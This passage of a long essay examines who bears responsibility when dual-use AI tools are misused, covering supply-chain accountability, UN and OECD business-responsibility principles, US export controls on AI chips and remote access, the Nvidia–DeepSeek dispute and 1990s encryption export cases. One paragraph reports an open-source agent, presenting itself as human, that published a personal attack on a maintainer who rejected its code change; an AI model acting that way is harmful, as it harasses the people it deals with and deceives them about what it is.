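The same interviews contain exceptions. One team removed parts of its software that made it too easy to turn a system that finds faces in a picture into one that identifies whose faces they are. The team knew that people could still train such a system themselves, but it would take more work. Another company cancelled a contract after news reports about how the customer was using its framework. A third team received a request to track garment workers, and one member saw from the videos that the workers were there from six in the morning until nine at night. Her team kept putting the project off until the client lost interest. Several participants also wanted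 to know more about where their work ended up.

Interviews like these can show how people explain themselves, but not how common each explanation is. Widder and Nafus found participants through public email addresses, their own contacts, paid services and referrals, and only one of the 27 identified as a woman. They also had no comparison group of engineers who build software in a less modular way, so the study can't show that modularity causes the attitude. Long supply chains and the wish to avoid awkward questions might be enough to produce it.

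The study also cannot show whether the engineers are wrong. The man with the pipe machinery described roughly how the component-part doctrine treats the supplier of a sound part. Widder and Nafus make a stronger case against the belief that a person has either full control over later uses or no responsibility for them. The team with the face detector had partial control and used it, and some developers try something similar with licences that forbid harmful uses.

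Widder and Nafus propose three approaches. Companies could keep the modules and state clearly who deals with which harms. They could strengthen the connections between modules, for example by having customers ask suppliers whether the people in a dataset gave consent, as buyers of physical goods often ask about working conditions. Or developers could give up general-purpose modules and build each system with the people it will affect. One team spent 19 months meeting weekly with community health workers in North Carolina to design an intake form for them. Widder and Nafus admit that it is unclear how developers who take this last approach should choose their compilers. A numerical library seems to need the second approach, because its whole value is that strangers can reuse it.

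### Dividing responsibility along the chain

Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh doubt that regulators can usually find one organisation that controls an AI system. In their 2023 paper, *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains*, they identify four features of the supply chains behind such systems. Several organisations depend on one another, sometimes without knowing it. The organisations and the data they exchange keep changing. Large providers operate in many markets and at several stages of production. The chains increasingly rely on a few providers that may be too important to punish severely.

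*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes what happens when someone harmed by an AI product seeks help. The company that sold the product blames the supplier of the model, and the supplier blames the way the company installed it. The paper calls this a "nobody's fault" environment, in which the person may go from one support desk to another without success. It distinguishes four things the person might want. Recourse stops the harm, repair corrects it, reparation compensates for it, and prevention keeps it from happening.

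The woman in the photographs would need different people for recourse, repair, reparation and prevention. A host or cloud provider can offer recourse by deleting the model or closing the account. Full repair is probably impossible once copies have spread. Reparation should come first from the man who made the images, and perhaps from a company that ignored her complaint. PyTorch's developers could offer her a little prevention, but no useful recourse, repair or reparation.

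Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, suggest four criteria for dividing responsibility: what each organisation contributed to the risk, what it knew, what it controlled and what it could have prevented. They consider businesses such as banks, whose AI systems may do something nobody wanted. Current regulation puts nearly all the responsibility on the bank. The developer knows most about the model's weaknesses and the bank knows most about how it will use the model, but commercial secrecy often keeps them from sharing this information. Reed and colleagues would keep the bank primarily responsible and add duties for its suppliers.

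Microsoft, a large cloud provider, helped to fund this research, so readers have reason to check who ends up with the duties. In fact, the four criteria give cloud providers many of them. In cases of misuse, the customer is the source of the harm rather than a bank trying to obey the rules, so a provider can't rely on the customer for information. Its own records and victims' complaints matter more.

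Some arrangements may leave nobody to hold to account. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) examines OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. One OpenClaw agent proposed a change to Matplotlib, a widely used charting library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. The agent had a human-seeming identity on several sites, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. It depended on the framework's developers, model suppliers, plug-in developers and its operator, all working under a licence that disclaims liability.

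Nguyen and colleagues drew up 20 conditions that make accountability impossible as long as an arrangement stays as it is, and found 17 of them in this case. They judged this themselves from three public documents, so the count is only a rough guide. "Impossible" also seems too strong when applied to the developers of the OpenClaw framework. They wrote the standard template that told the agent it was not a chatbot and was "becoming someone". They could change that text in a few minutes, or make agents disclose that they are software.

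### Causing harm, contributing to it and being linked to it

The Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, give companies an existing scale for shared responsibility. They are not binding law, but many governments and companies refer to them. The principles set out three ways a business can be involved in harm.

A company that causes harm should stop, prevent it from happening again and provide a remedy. A company that contributes to harm by others should end its contribution, use whatever influence it has to reduce the rest of the harm, and help with the remedy. A company that has done neither, but whose products or services are directly linked to the harm through a business relationship, should use its influence over the wrongdoer, try to gain more if it has too little, and consider ending the relationship. It doesn't have to provide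 a remedy, though it may choose to help with one.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses the same scale in its guidelines for multinational companies. Under its 2018 general guidance on due diligence, a company contributes to a harm only if its part is substantial, which depends on how far it encouraged the harm, how foreseeable the harm was and whether it did anything to reduce it. Merely creating the general conditions in which harm is possible is not enough. The guidance covers every industry and does not single out suppliers of software or computing, so applying it to them takes some interpretation.

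PyTorch seems a clear case of creating general conditions. The companies that pay for its development are at most linked to the abuse, and even that is doubtful because they have no relationship with someone who copies the code. A cloud provider is directly linked to what its customer does. It should have a channel for complaints and act on good ones. If it keeps serving a customer it knows to be an abuser, it moves towards contributing to the abuse. John Ruggie, who led the work on the UN principles, described a continuum between the two along which a company can move. An author who publishes a script with instructions for undressing a classmate is contributing from the start.

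The scale is useful because a company can owe something without being an accomplice. It is weak on its own, since a company that ignores it faces embarrassment more often than a penalty. It applies to businesses, so it offers no guidance to volunteers.

### If everyone is responsible

Thompson takes seriously the familiar objection that when everyone is responsible, nobody is. The 9/11 Commission deliberately avoided blaming individuals, and critics complained that it had therefore failed to hold anyone accountable. Thompson adds that blaming individuals also has limits, because the harm in a large disaster may exceed what the individual mistakes seem to add up to.

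Part of the objection wrongly treats responsibility as a fixed amount that people divide, so that a larger share for the host means a smaller one for the abuser. When two people together push a third into a river, each is fully responsible for it. Likewise, the man who made the deepfakes remains fully responsible for making them, whatever anyone else did.

The other part of the objection is practical, and better supported. The interviews suggest that engineers often leave a problem alone when they expect somebody else to deal with it. Thompson proposes naming people in advance who must watch for faults in an organisation and correct them, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they fail. He notices the irony of solving a problem of too many hands by adding more, but the new ones have precise duties. They need to be both independent and well informed, which can conflict, because the people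 who know an organisation best usually have friends or careers in it.

Another worry is that shared responsibility would ask too much of volunteers. Suppose one person spends evenings maintaining a free library with 100,000 users. Checking each user for one minute would take nearly 1,700 hours, or about ten months of full-time work, and would reveal almost nothing. A volunteer who had to do this would reasonably give up the project, and everyone who relied on it would be worse off.

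Responsibility for a shared tool can take other forms. The same volunteer could say in the documentation what the library is for, refuse a contribution whose main use is to hurt people, and pass on a serious report to the site that hosts the files. These tasks might take a few hours a year. If even that is too much, the volunteer could ask for help or announce that they have stopped maintaining the library.

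Larger projects can do more. Since 2022 PyTorch has belonged to a foundation backed by several of the richest technology companies. The foundation could pay someone to consider misuse before each release, especially when a new feature has a narrow purpose such as copying a face or a voice. The companies that profit from a free library can also afford this more easily than the volunteers who write it.

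A host or cloud provider has more responsibility than any of these because it can still refuse a customer. It needs enough staff to read complaints, the authority to act on them quickly and a way for wrongly accused customers to appeal. These duties differ in size because makers differ in what they can know and do, so the volunteer has very little to feel guilty about.

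## The view that governments should decide who may use the tools

Some people think that when the danger is serious enough, governments, rather than hosts and cloud providers, should decide which countries, organisations and uses are off limits. Makers would then have to find out who their customers are and obey the government's rules. On this view, a maker who follows the rules has done enough, and one who breaks them is at fault even if no harm follows.

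### Why leave it to governments

A cloud company may know that a customer is a drug-discovery firm in Singapore, but it probably doesn't know whether the firm's owners also work for an army, or how close a rival state is to a new weapon. Governments know some of these things but cannot publish most of them.

Competition also makes it hard for companies to act alone. Suppose a data-centre operator earns $30 million a year from a customer it has doubts about. If it refuses the customer, a rival takes the contract, and the operator has given up that income only to delay the customer by a few weeks. Every operator might prefer that nobody served this customer, but none can bring that about by itself. As with filters on image hosts, a rule that binds them all would solve the problem.

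Another argument concerns who has the right to decide. A few companies supply much of the world's rented computing, so a blacklist shared by several of them could shut out a university or a whole country, and those excluded could not vote the managers out of office. A government answers to voters and has to publish its rules. A company that is denied a US export licence can appeal within the Commerce Department, although US law gives the courts little power to review such decisions.

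These arguments suit threats from armies and rival states much better than ordinary abuse. Since 2023 American exporters have needed a licence to send China the RTX 4090, a gaming card with enough memory to fine-tune an image model on photos of someone's face. Someone in the United States who wants to make sexual images of a colleague can buy the same card in a shop.

### What American export rules cover

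The Export Administration Regulations govern exports of American goods, software and know-how that have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces them, and since October 2022 it has required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China. It rates chips by "total processing performance", roughly the trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100, a common chip for training large models, does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its rating is just under 16,000.

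The control depends on where the buyer is headquartered as well as where the chips are sent. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply a firm headquartered in China even if the office receiving the chips is in another country.

Published software is outside the regulations. *§ 734.7 Published*, in the government's online Code of Federal Regulations, counts software as published when its maker has made it available to the public without restricting who may pass it on. Posting it on an open website is enough. PyTorch, XLA and DeepSpeed all qualify. As far as these regulations go, their developers may let a Chinese weapons laboratory download the code on the same terms as everyone else.

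The regulations still cover some encryption software unless its source code is public and meets further conditions, a remnant of the controls of the 1990s. They also still cover files that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a gun or a gun's frame. The rule for gun files resembles the *Cox* test of whether a service is tailored to a wrong, because it covers a file with only one use and exempts the general program that runs the printer.

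Oddly, the exemption puts a heavier burden on developers who limit access because they worry about misuse. A tool released to everybody is outside the regulations, but one given only to vetted researchers who promise not to share it has not been published, so it remains subject to them. The extra burden is usually small, since ordinary software needs a licence only for embargoed countries, blacklisted customers and forbidden uses, but the developer still has to check for these.

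Different rules apply to helping a particular user. Section 744.6 of the regulations forbids Americans to "support" certain activities without a licence, including work on weapons of mass destruction and work for the military intelligence services of China and several other countries. Support includes performing any contract or service that a person knows may assist the activity, even if the software involved is free and public. An American engineer may publish a faster way of training models, but needs a licence to install it for a Chinese military intelligence unit.

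Under these regulations, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness when a person deliberately avoids the facts. This standard is stricter than the one in *Cox* but more lenient than negligence, which also covers people who honestly failed to consider the facts.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

For years the regulations were weakest for cloud services, where makers keep the most control. The bureau advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the American law firm Wiley Rein. It took the same view of software that foreigners used on an American server but could not download. Chinese companies could therefore rent H100s that they could not buy.

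In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule for American companies that rent out computing. They would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses, verify the customer's identity before providing service, and make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have had to report any foreign customer who was training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department could have ordered the companies to restrict particular customers or countries.

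The Biden administration left office without issuing a final version, and on 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting duty. The department could still revive the identity checks, because they rest on an order that Trump signed in 2021. Lawmakers have since proposed something much weaker. In June 2026 two members of the House introduced a Cloud Security Act under which cloud providers could voluntarily report suspected misuse to the department (IANS, *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole*, 2026).

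In its last days, the Biden administration had also issued a far broader rule, the AI diffusion rule of January 2025, which sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close partners could buy advanced chips almost freely, and countries under an American arms embargo could buy almost none. Most other countries were each limited to the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s up to 2027, though cloud companies that met security conditions could get more.

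The diffusion rule also created the first export control on the weights (parameters) of AI models. It applied only to closed models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves, and only to those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Ten thousand H100s running at full speed would need nearly four months to perform that many. The rule also exempted closed models trained with less computing than the largest open model, because anyone could download that model's weights and restricting the closed ones would have achieved little.

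Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the diffusion rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. Two days earlier, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule remained in the regulations until November 2026, when the department's Bureau of Industry and Security formally withdrew it and deleted the category for model weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

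The bureau's guidance of 13 May 2025 concerned how customers used rented computing. Suppliers might need a licence to sell chips to a cloud company if they knew it would use them to train models for a Chinese firm, and that the models would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Americans who helped with the training might also need one. A Chinese firm could still rent chips to build a shopping assistant, or a general-purpose model with no known military customer.

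In January 2026 the US government agreed to consider licences for selling the H200, a newer Nvidia chip, to China. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) require know-your-customer checks. Buyers must screen out unauthorised remote users, and applicants must list any remote users based in, or owned from, China, Russia and six other places.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The rule that finally addressed renting followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that supplies Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in South-East Asia. The Justice Department is investigating Megaspeed over possible breaches of export controls. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed, as Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect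 access to American AI*.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know the centre will give significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A data centre that starts serving such companies after buying its chips also needs a licence. Data centres that were already serving them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Officials decide each application on its merits. The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or posts to show people.

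Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence unless the buyer is American-owned and the supplier files reports. The bureau regards these countries as places where chips are likely to be diverted.

Computing power becomes "significant" above 12 million points of total processing performance, which is about 750 H100s. The limit covers a single data centre or several that work together as one. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that the final training of its V3 model took 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s. The same training would take about five months on 750 H800s. A laboratory with DeepSeek's skill could train a model of that kind without crossing the limit, but a model that needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take more than four years.

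The new duty also applies only when someone sends chips abroad or changes their use there, so a Chinese company can apparently still rent chips in a Virginia data centre. The Remote Access Security Act would fill that gap. Its Senate sponsors argue that the present statute does not explicitly cover remote access (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). The House passed its version by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (The Lobby's bill tracker, *Remote Access Security Act*), but the Senate has not voted on it.

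The House version of the U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location than the item, when the commerce secretary judges that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. Export law counts software as an item, so the bureau could restrict access to a hosted program as well as to a chip. Someone who only offers PyTorch for download would be unaffected, but offering PyTorch on rented H100s would provide access to the H100s. The definition also covers access on a "negligent" basis, which seems to mean that a careless provider could break the rules. That would bring this part of export law close to the foresight view, though the bill doesn't change the standard for criminal punishment.

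### What a cloud provider can see

A limit on rented computing works only if someone notices when a customer crosses it. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed giving this job to cloud companies, much as governments make banks identify their depositors. They saw an advantage over chip controls, because a cloud provider can adjust or suspend a customer's access to computing at any time, whereas a supplier cannot easily take back a chip it has sold. They wanted the duty to apply only above a high, adjustable threshold of computing use, to spare ordinary developers.

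*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) develops the idea by treating cloud providers as intermediary regulators, private companies that do some of a regulator's work. Providers would secure the systems they run, keep records for policymakers, verify what customers are doing, and act against customers who break the rules.

A provider can learn a good deal without opening a customer's files. Its records show how many chips the customer rented, of which type and for how long, and often how much data passed between them. Training a very large model tends to keep thousands of chips busy for weeks, constantly exchanging data. Answering users' questions requires less traffic between machines, and the load rises and falls with the time of day. Heim and colleagues concluded that providers can use such information to tell whether a large job is training a model or running one, and how much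 computing it has used.

The purpose of a computing job is not visible from the outside. A model that predicts how proteins fold may look much the same as one that picks bombing targets, and a customer who divides the work between two providers shows each of them only half. Middlemen hide still more, because the owner of a data centre may see only the company that signed the lease. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) recounts a *New York Times* report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre for the Chinese company Alibaba.

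The November rule avoids some of this difficulty because it depends on who owns the customer instead of what the customer is doing. The exemption for recommender systems brings the difficulty back. Online retailers train recommenders on the same kinds of chips used for language models, and many now build both, so a data centre may have to rely on the customer to say which kind it is training.

American financial institutions must report suspicious transactions and risk penalties if they miss one, so they file a great many reports. The Treasury's financial-crime office received about 4.6 million in the 2023 financial year. Cloud companies under a similar duty would probably do the same, and officials would have to search the reports for the few important cases. Such reports would not help the woman in the photographs, because fitting a model to her face takes too little computing to stand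 out.

### Nvidia and DeepSeek

DeepSeek surprised the industry in early 2025 with models that performed about as well as much more expensive American ones. A year later John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), wrote to the commerce secretary about documents the committee had obtained from Nvidia. Moolenaar said they showed that Nvidia's staff had helped DeepSeek train far more efficiently, through an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". Nvidia had also proposed selling DeepSeek's model as a ready-to-run product for businesses. Moolenaar cited reports that Chinese military hospitals and mobilisation offices had since begun using DeepSeek's models.

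DeepSeek had trained on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed with slower links between chips to comply with the 2022 export limits. The US government restricted the H800 as well in October 2023. Moolenaar complains that Nvidia's good engineering advice made up for the weaker chips and so partly defeated the purpose of the controls.

Nvidia said, in a passage Moolenaar quotes, that it did the work to promote its ecosystem and improve its products. Huang, then chief executive, had told CNN in July 2025 that there was no need to worry about the Chinese military using American chips, since it could not rely on technology that Washington might cut off at any time. That argument is weaker for downloadable models like DeepSeek's, because no one can cut off access to a copy once it has been downloaded.

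The published evidence doesn't show how much Nvidia's help mattered. Moolenaar's letter quotes a boast in an internal Nvidia document that V3 needed only 2.788 million chip-hours, but DeepSeek had already published the same figure in a report in December 2024. The letter does not separate the gains due to Nvidia's engineers from those DeepSeek made by itself.

If Nvidia had posted the same techniques on its website, DeepSeek could have used them and the export regulations would not have applied. Working with DeepSeek directly was different because Nvidia's engineers knew whose problem they were solving, tailored the solution to it, and could have stopped. Conway's order in the *Garcia* case treated such tailoring as a sign of involvement in a customer's product. An engineer who tailors help to one customer has less excuse for not asking who the customer is than the author of a public manual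 does.

Asking might not have helped. Moolenaar concedes that when Nvidia and DeepSeek worked together, DeepSeek looked like a civilian laboratory, was not on any American blacklist and had no public record of military work. On the intent view Nvidia did nothing wrong, and the foresight view gives only a weak case against it. Moolenaar also does not accuse Nvidia of breaking a rule. Under the ban on supporting military work, Nvidia would have needed a licence only if it had known of a forbidden use.

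Moolenaar concludes that China's policy of combining civilian and military development makes it impossible to tell civilian customers from military ones. If that is right, checking customers individually is pointless, and the workable options are to help every Chinese company or none. Only a government can impose that choice on all suppliers, and this is a better argument for letting governments decide than the claim that officials are better informed. In this case, the American government had missed whatever Nvidia missed.

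### China's draft list

China may soon require its own makers to get permission before exporting some of their technology. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the ministry wants to prevent misuse, among other aims, and expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

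Under the draft, a Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model on computers abroad, but could still let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Washington, by contrast, has just restricted remote use of its chips and dropped its control on model weights. Each government has focused on what it fears losing. China's developers keep control of a model that runs on their own servers, while American officials worry that renting a chip is nearly as good as owning it.

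The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. Its exemption is close to the American one but seems to protect makers less. An American developer can take a new library outside the export regulations by publishing it, without permission. A Chinese developer would apparently still need a licence, though an easier one, before first publishing a new technique on the list. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, so foreign developers would notice if officials began to refuse or delay these licences.

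### Overreach, lost sales and open projects

Critics of export controls doubt that governments decide on security grounds alone. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026) that they had never seen this happen before. Tang reported that Trump suggested the commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Weighing trade against security is part of a government's job, but the official permission a maker relies on may reflect a trade negotiation, and it does not make a sale harmless.

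Foreign data centres have a more direct complaint, because a Malaysian company that rents computing to a Chinese one now needs a licence from Washington, even though Malaysia allows the deal. Morrison Foerster's lawyers also say that several of the bureau's claims about whether arrangements made before the rule were legal are contestable. Supporters reply that the chips are American and that a ban on buying them has little effect if anyone can rent them. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Moolenaar called the rule an important step in keeping chips out of "ill-intentioned hands". The rule's threshold exempts smaller customers, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

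American suppliers fear that controls will cost them customers and create competitors. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure and said that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in about four years. Chinese companies had turned to domestic suppliers such as Huawei. Nvidia has an interest in this argument, and Chinese chipmakers might have taken much of the market anyway, since their government had been promoting them for years. Supporters of the controls answer that buyers elsewhere have been eager to take whatever Nvidia can make, so the company doesn't necessarily lose a sale when China can't buy a chip, though this would be less true if demand for AI chips fell.

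Beijing made a broader objection in July 2026, when members of Congress tried to add three measures on chip exports to the annual defence bill. It called American curbs a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The criticism was less persuasive after China published its own list three months later.

Open-source projects have more reason to worry about government restrictions on their contributors than on their code. In October 2024 the Linux kernel project removed about a dozen Russians from its list of maintainers because of sanctions on Russian companies. They could still download and change the kernel, but they lost their formal roles in a project that some had served for years. PyTorch could face a similar problem. Huawei has been on an American trade blacklist since 2019, and in 2023 it joined the foundation that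 runs PyTorch. It can take part because the work is public. A rule against technical cooperation with blacklisted companies, even on public work, could force the project to expel Huawei or to split into American and Chinese versions, each with fewer people looking for errors.

Defenders of export controls reply that the published-software exemption already prevents this, and that nobody in charge proposes to abolish it. In 2023, however, several members of Congress tried to get around it by urging the administration to restrict Americans from working with China on RISC-V, a free and public standard for designing processors. Officials wrote the exemption and can narrow it without Congress, as they did for gun files in 2020. Doing the same for a numerical library would be much harder, because millions of people worldwide already have copies.

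## Can published code be kept from misusers? The encryption export controls

The American government has tried before to control the export of software that anyone could copy. For decades the State Department kept strong encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, on the United States Munitions List alongside tanks and missiles. Exporters needed a licence for it. Officials worried that foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers would use encryption to hide their communications from American intelligence agencies.

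Encryption also protected banks, shoppers and dissidents, so it was as dual-use as PyTorch. Supporters of the controls thought a licence requirement would keep encryption from misusers, or at least delay them. Opponents answered that determined people would get it anyway and only law-abiding users would go without.

### Pretty Good Privacy

In June 1991 a program called Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, appeared on Usenet, a network of online discussion groups. Its author, the American programmer Philip Zimmermann, gave it away. Anyone with a home computer could use it to encrypt email that, as far as outsiders knew, no intelligence agency could read. Copies soon reached other countries, and federal prosecutors in California spent three years investigating whether someone had illegally exported a munition. Zimmermann maintained throughout that he had not put the program on the internet himself,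 according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996).

On 11 January 1996 William Keane, one of the prosecutors, wrote to Zimmermann's lawyer, Dubois, that the investigation was over. The government gave no reason. In *News Release*, Dubois (1996) suggested that Zimmermann might not have broken the law. Prosecutors might also have feared a ruling that posting software on an American site was not an export, or that the controls were unconstitutional. Dubois warned that exporting encryption software was still illegal. McCullagh (1996), in *Zimmermann case is dropped*, forwarded a similar warning from Keane to a mailing list for privacy activists: "I caution people against concluding the Internet is now free for export."

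The investigation therefore settled nothing about the law. It didn't stop PGP from spreading either. Weise (1996) reported in *U.S. Attorney Won't Prosecute Author of Computer Encryption Program* that the program was already in wide use when the case ended.

The rules also did not cover printed matter. In 1994 the State Department told an engineer, Phil Karn, that he could export a textbook on cryptography but needed a licence for a floppy disk holding the code printed in it. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book the next year. An anonymous article on phreak-fm (2026) suggests that a reader abroad could scan the book and have working code within hours, which is probably optimistic. When European volunteers did this with a later version of PGP in 1997, over 70 people spent more than 1,000 hours scanning and correcting more than 6,000 pages. But controls on code generally have the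 weakness that only one group has to do this work, and everyone else can then download the result.

### Three lawsuits over code as speech

Three Americans sued over the controls, arguing that code is speech protected by the US Constitution. An overview from Harvard's Belfer Center describes the suits, which went to three different federal courts. Karn's suit was about the floppy disk, and an appeals court sent it back to the trial judge without deciding whether the code was speech.

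Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. Its source code, the form of a program that people write and read, filled fewer than four printed pages. When Bernstein asked whether he could publish it, the State Department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he would need a licence for the code, a paper describing the method, and instructions in English. Officials later dropped their claim over the paper.

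Bernstein had partly meant Snuffle as a criticism of the rules, which covered encryption but not one-way hash functions. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length code, which programmers use for jobs such as checking a file for errors. Snuffle could turn a suitable hash function into an encryption system, but could not encrypt anything without one. Under the rules, anyone could export the general-purpose hash function, but Snuffle, the few pages that adapted it for encryption, counted as a weapon.

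In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled two to one for Bernstein. Judge Betty Fletcher (1999), in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, reasoned that cryptographers express ideas in source code much as mathematicians do in equations. The government argued that code was different because it could control a computer, but Fletcher did not think this practical function removed its protection as speech. The export rules required authors to get permission before publishing, which American courts rarely accept unless officials must follow clear criteria and decide quickly. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They faced no deadline after referring an application to the president, and no court could review a refusal.

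Fletcher stressed that the decision was narrow. She did not hold that all software is expressive, and she took no position on object code, the form a computer runs directly. The government had not argued that publishing Snuffle would put the country in immediate danger, which might have justified stopping publication. As evidence that the rules were silencing people, she cited software vendors who had told the National Research Council that they had good reason not to criticise the controls in public, because they depended on the officials who ran them.

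Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that academics sometimes use code to explain their ideas, and thought Bernstein might have a good claim about his own work. But he saw exporting encryption code as supplying a tool, because most people who want the code want to run it. PyTorch is similar, since far more people run it than read its code.

Fletcher's opinion is no longer law. A majority of the court's active judges granted the government's request for a rehearing by a larger group of judges, so Chief Judge Hug's order of 30 September 1999, in *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*, withdrew the opinion without commenting on whether it was right. The rehearing never happened because the government loosened the rules first. Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* recounts that the appeals court sent the case back in April 2000, and that in 2003 the trial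 judge ruled that Bernstein no longer had standing, the concrete injury a person needs in order to sue. The same judge had held in 1996 that source code is speech.

The third plaintiff, Peter Junger, taught a course in Ohio on computers and the law and wanted to put encryption programs on the course website. The Commerce Department, which had taken over the controls on civilian encryption in 1996, told him he needed a licence for four of his five programs. It let him export a printed chapter of his textbook but required a licence for any electronic copy that contained the controlled code. In April 2000 a federal appeals court ruled that the Constitution protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

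Chief Judge Boyce Martin's opinion in that case, *Junger v. Daley* (Martin, 2000), also allowed the government to take account of what code does. National security could outweigh free speech, but officials had to show that the harm was real and that the rule would reduce it "in a direct and material way". The dispute over containment therefore mattered legally, because officials would have struggled to meet this test if foreigners could easily get equally strong encryption elsewhere. Martin found that the record did not settle the matter and sent the case back for the trial court to consider the new rules.

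The new rules, from January 2000, let people post publicly available encryption source code without waiting for a licence if they told the government where they had posted it. Companies could sell strong encryption to most foreign customers after officials reviewed the product once. Most of the controls that the three men had fought were gone, so no court ever decided whether those controls were justified.

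### What code does

The next important ruling concerned DVDs, which Hollywood studios encrypted so that only licensed players could show them. In 1999 a program called DeCSS appeared that removed the encryption. The studios sued Eric Corley, who had published DeCSS on the website of his hacker magazine, *2600*, under a 1998 law that bans distributing such programs. A trial judge ordered him to take it down and stop linking to other copies.

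In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, agreed that programs can be speech. But the judges upheld the order because it targeted what DeCSS did to a DVD, and would have applied even if nobody could learn anything from reading the code. They compared the program to a skeleton key with a slogan on it. Corley's side had compared it to a blueprint or a recipe, but the judges answered that a recipe is useless until a person understands and follows it, whereas a program may need only a click to run.

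Such a restriction still has to serve a substantial public interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. DeCSS had one function, so banning it restricted little else. A ban on publishing PyTorch would be much harder to defend, because researchers would lose the main tool they use to share methods, nearly all of which are lawful. A program that only undresses people in photographs would be easier to ban. Model weights would probably have a weaker claim to protection than source code, because hardly anyone can read them.

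The trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, had written that once somebody releases a program for getting past a security measure, "the only rational assumption" is that people will use it. Each person who receives a copy can send out more, so harm could spread before anyone could stop it. The Second Circuit quoted this reasoning at length. Opponents of the encryption controls had also pointed to how easily copies spread, but concluded that controls were pointless.

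Both sides had a point, because easy copying makes the first publication more serious and later restrictions less useful. The order stopped Corley but did little to contain DeCSS. By the time of the ruling, hundreds of other sites had copies and supporters had printed the code on T-shirts.

None of these rulings decided whether an author is responsible for crimes that others commit with published code. That became the issue in the prosecutions over Tornado Cash, a tool for hiding the source of cryptocurrency payments. *Corley* did touch on intent. Kaplan forbade linking to a site only if the person who made the link knew that the site offered DeCSS, knew that offering it was illegal, and linked to it to spread the program. The Second Circuit didn't decide whether the test had to be that strict, but it rejected the argument that a ban on linking requires an intent to cause harm.

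### Export-grade encryption

The controls had more effect on companies than on Zimmermann. To comply with them, Netscape in the 1990s offered Americans a strong version of its browser and most foreigners a deliberately weakened one. The weakened version used "export-grade" keys of 40 bits, which allow about a trillion possibilities. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found one in eight days by trying keys on about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. Finding one of the American version's 128-bit keys this way would have taken about 300 trillion trillion times as long.

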